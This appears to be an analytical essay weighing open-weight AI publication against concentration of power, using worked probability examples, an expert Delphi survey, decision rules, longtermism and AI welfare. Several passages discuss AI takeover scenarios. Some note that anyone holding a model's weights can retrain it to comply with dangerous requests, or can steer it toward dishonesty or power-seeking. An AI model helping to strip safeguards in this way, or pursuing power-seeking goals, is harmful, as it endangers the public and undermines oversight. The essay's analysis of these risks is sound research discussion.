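Suppose that publishing the weights of leading models would raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 2% to 3% and lower the chance of permanent rule by a few people from 4% to 2.5%. Publication adds one percentage point to the first risk and takes 1.5 points off the second. If we ignore benefits and all other risks, it does more harm than good only if

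1 × badness of a misuse catastrophe > 1.5 × badness of permanent rule

A misuse catastrophe would have to be more than 1.5 times as bad as the other catastrophe for the verdict to turn against publication. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should favour publication, because it lowers the total chance of disaster from 6% to 5.5% (assuming they can't both happen).

Changing one number at a time shows how fragile this result is:

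| Change to the example | Spread is worse only if a misuse catastrophe is |
|---|---|
| No change | More than 1.5 times as bad as permanent rule |
| Spread raises the misuse risk to only 2.5% | More than 3 times as bad |
| Spread raises the misuse risk to 5% | More than half as bad |
| Spread lowers the risk of permanent rule to only 3.5% | More than half as bad |
| Both risks start ten points higher but change by the same amounts | More than 1.5 times as bad |

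The verdict depends on how much spread changes each risk, not on how likely each disaster was to begin with. The changes are harder to estimate than the starting risks. If spread took the form of more subscriptions instead, it might raise the misuse risk to 2.1% and the risk of permanent rule to 4.5%. Spread would then be worse regardless of how bad one disaster is compared with the other, unless its benefits made up for both increases.

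People also disagree about how bad each disaster would be. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, although training them to be economically productive could change that. A commenter on LessWrong replied that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that rule by humans would probably be better. Someone persuaded by Forethought should worry more about concentrated power than someone who sides with the commenter, even if the two agree on how likely each disaster is.

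Benefits can also change the result. Suppose a misuse catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and someone considers permanent rule as bad as 50 million deaths. In the original example, publication adds a million expected deaths through misuse and removes the equivalent of 750,000 by making permanent rule less likely. The net loss is equivalent to 250,000 deaths. If open models also saved 10,000 lives a year by giving medical advice to people who could get none elsewhere, they would make up for this loss in 25 years.

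### What 272 experts expected

No survey has measured these changes, but Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts how likely various AI catastrophes were by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy.

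The experts considered two futures. In one, companies and governments carried on as before. In the other, they took practical and cost-effective precautions. The average chances of catastrophe were:

| Risk | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |

Weapons and cyberattacks, the main fear of people who would restrict AI, and power centralisation, the main fear of people who would disperse it, both stay above 10% even with precautions. The gap between them is too small to mean much. Without precautions, the plausible range for the average was 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12% to 25% for power centralisation. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% included power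 centralisation.

These figures describe how large the risks are, not how spreading AI would change them, so they can't settle whether to spread it. Saeri and colleagues also left the precautions vague on purpose, so one expert may have imagined a ban on publishing dangerous models and another laws against monopolies. These policies could work against each other, so we can't assume that one set of precautions would reduce all three risks to the levels in the table.

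The categories are broad too. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expects AI to benefit mainly the rich does not necessarily expect a dictatorship. "Dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, and overlaps with weapons. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion but killed no one would count as a catastrophe, as would permanent authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues concede that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

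The probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, which would kill around 800 million people or more. But the surveyed experts answered months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and some might now give a higher figure for cyberattacks.

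### When reducing one risk raises another

Precautions against misalignment can make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. Such AI might take control from humanity if it pursued goals of its own, but if it reliably did what its owners wanted, they might use it to take control themselves. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his orders, so training it to follow instructions makes it more useful to him.

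Some methods that make AI safer can also make it more dangerous. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers use this to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can retrain a model can use the same method to teach it to comply. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make a model more or less honest, or more or less prone to seek power. Customers of a closed service normally can't change the model this way, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can.

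Progress on misalignment could therefore strengthen the case against publishing weights. Suppose a new training method lowers the chance of an AI takeover by three percentage points, but the resulting model raises the chance of catastrophic misuse by one point if only vetted people can use it, or by four points if everyone can download it. For someone who considers the two disasters equally bad, the method would be worth using only if access were restricted.

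The conflict isn't inevitable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI system aligned with everyone's interests, not just its owners', would have no reason to help a few people dominate the rest. A system with fixed goals would also be harder to redirect than one that adopts whatever goals its owners currently have, though this would make it harder to correct if the developer had given it the wrong goals. Even perfect alignment with everyone's interests may be of little use if a thief can retrain the model.

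They are more hopeful about rules for people and companies. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm should reduce both dangers, or at least one without increasing the other. Publishing weights is harder to judge because it can reduce one danger while increasing the other.

### Different rules for the same facts

Even people who agreed on every probability could choose differently. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) starts with the easy case, in which one option is never worse than another and sometimes better, and reports that decision theorists agree on rejecting the inferior option. For example, if a developer can fix a fault in a model before release with no downside, it should. The choice is harder when each option is better in some circumstances.

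Suppose a government must choose between spreading advanced AI widely and restricting it to a few organisations. It doesn't know whether attackers or rulers will turn out to be the main danger. The table gives invented scores for the harm that would follow, with higher scores meaning more harm:

| | Attackers are the main danger | Rulers are the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI widely | 100 | 10 |
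| Restrict it | 80 | 90 |

Restriction helps only a little against attackers because some of them would steal the model or build their own. A government could compare the options by any of three rules that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses:

- Expected value favours spreading AI if the two dangers are equally likely, with an expected harm of 55 against 85 for restricting it. Spreading is better unless the government is more than 80% sure that attackers are the main danger.
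- Maximin looks only at the worst that could happen under each option. That is 100 with spread and 90 with restriction, so it favours restriction.
- Minimax regret asks how much worse each option could turn out than the alternative. Spreading AI could cost 20 extra points and restricting it could cost 80, so this rule favours spreading.

Following maximin here means accepting 80 extra points of harm in one case to avoid 20 in the other, even though the rule sounds prudent. Minimax regret avoids that mistake, but it doesn't use probabilities either. Both rules are most attractive when nobody can estimate the odds. Expected value makes better use of good estimates, but with invented ones its results can seem more precise than they are.

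The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" which, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of existential risk. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but it doesn't settle which regulation a government should choose when both spreading AI and restricting it could end in catastrophe. For example, a law that prevented misuse by giving one ministry the only powerful AI would create the risk that the ministry abuses its power.

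### People alive now and people who may live later

Another approach gives priority to the people AI is already harming. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) worry that dramatic warnings about extinction distract from present injustice. They note that many of these warnings come from technology leaders, who have a financial interest in how AI is regulated. They also criticise longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, because it could justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today.

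The philosopher Toby Ord defends longtermism by pointing out that future people could vastly outnumber us. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, asks us to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and to consider what we would then want people to do today. Jecker and colleagues reply that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who never come into existence are not wronged. Even if that's true, the eight billion people it killed would be wronged. So giving priority to living people is a reason to pay more attention to harms that are already happening, but not a reason to ignore extinction.

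This priority also doesn't settle whether spreading AI is wrong in general. Teenagers whom chatbots have encouraged to harm themselves and people living near polluting data centres need protection now. But patients without a doctor and tenants who can't afford a lawyer are present victims too. Concern for both groups would support providing AI where it helps and withdrawing it where it hurts, which is roughly what Jecker and colleagues mean when they ask for AI's risks and benefits to be distributed fairly.

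Counting future people makes permanent outcomes more important, which can favour publishing or withholding a model's weights. In the earlier example, publication added a million expected deaths through misuse and removed harm equal to 750,000 deaths by making permanent rule less likely. The second figure included only harm to people alive today. If permanent rule did the same harm to the next generation, the figure would double to 1.5 million, and publication would become the better choice. But if the misuse catastrophe were an epidemic that killed everyone, the loss of future generations would count against publication. A longtermist therefore needs to know which disasters would be permanent before deciding whether AI should spread.

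### If AI systems can suffer

AI systems might also be among the victims. If they can have good or bad experiences, spreading them more widely would create more of those experiences, because each additional user or business may require running more copies. Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system.

One response is to protect any system that has a significant chance of being able to suffer, as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) explains why this rule is hard to use. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign should have, and whether signs taken from humans and animals apply to AI. Until they resolve these questions, they can't tell which systems qualify.

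Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of being able to suffer, and ten million copies are running. The expected number of copies that can suffer is 10,000. But the copies are nearly identical, so probably either all ten million can suffer or none can. Doubling the number of copies would double the possible harm without changing the one in 1,000 chance that any of them can suffer.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) warns that the total welfare of AI systems may not track how many there are or how much work they do. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked experts about systems with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Some doubted that anyone could build such systems within ten years of the first digital mind. Others questioned whether adding up welfare across such different minds makes sense.

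AI systems could also have good welfare, in which case running more copies would be a benefit. The risk remains, because developers can't yet tell whether the welfare they are producing is good or bad. It also depends on how a model is spread. If researchers discovered that a certain kind of training caused suffering, a developer could stop using it on a closed model, but nobody could ensure that everyone with a downloaded copy did the same.

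Protecting AI systems could conflict with protecting people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that if every copy of an AI had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would hold most political power. It also warns that concern for AI welfare could limit the methods people use to prevent an AI takeover. Saeri and colleagues collected expert ratings of risks to AI welfare but left them out of their main results. Their scale had no category for harm to AI itself, and several experts said their scores reflected that gap, not a belief that AI welfare was unimportant.

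### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

People who study present injustice and people who study future dangers rarely discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and visible harm, while safety researchers have tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. An AI model classified 95.4% of the papers as not seriously engaging with the other field. Only 59 papers both discussed the disagreement and tried to connect the two sets of concerns.

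Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already worry might be more likely to study safety. We can't determine from the survey which explanation is right.

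In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, looking for the exact points where opposing arguments diverge. The models broke each argument into facts about the present, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and value judgements, including some the speaker left unstated. The analysis then paired optimists with pessimists to look for the disagreements from which the others followed.

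In disputes about extinction, 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry and personal AI assistants to block attacks by other systems. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Evidence about how quickly AI improves, or how well one system can defend against another, could in principle narrow their disagreement.

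Values seemed to matter more in disputes about AI companions. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that these companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this but doubted that contact with a machine could be as good as human company. About a third of the disagreements in this debate concerned values, though the debate was small enough that this share could be partly due to chance.

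These results come from podcast guests, who mostly argued about how dangerous AI is. Values probably matter more when the question is whether to spread AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that a release carried a 1% risk of disaster and still disagree about whether a company may impose that risk on people who never consented. In their own survey, Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that better evidence could settle most disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but not those about who should be responsible for it.

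Many real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will reach most people and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. Employment records could eventually answer both questions. They also disagree about how urgently a government should act for people who lose their jobs if the change makes society richer on average, which employment records can't settle.
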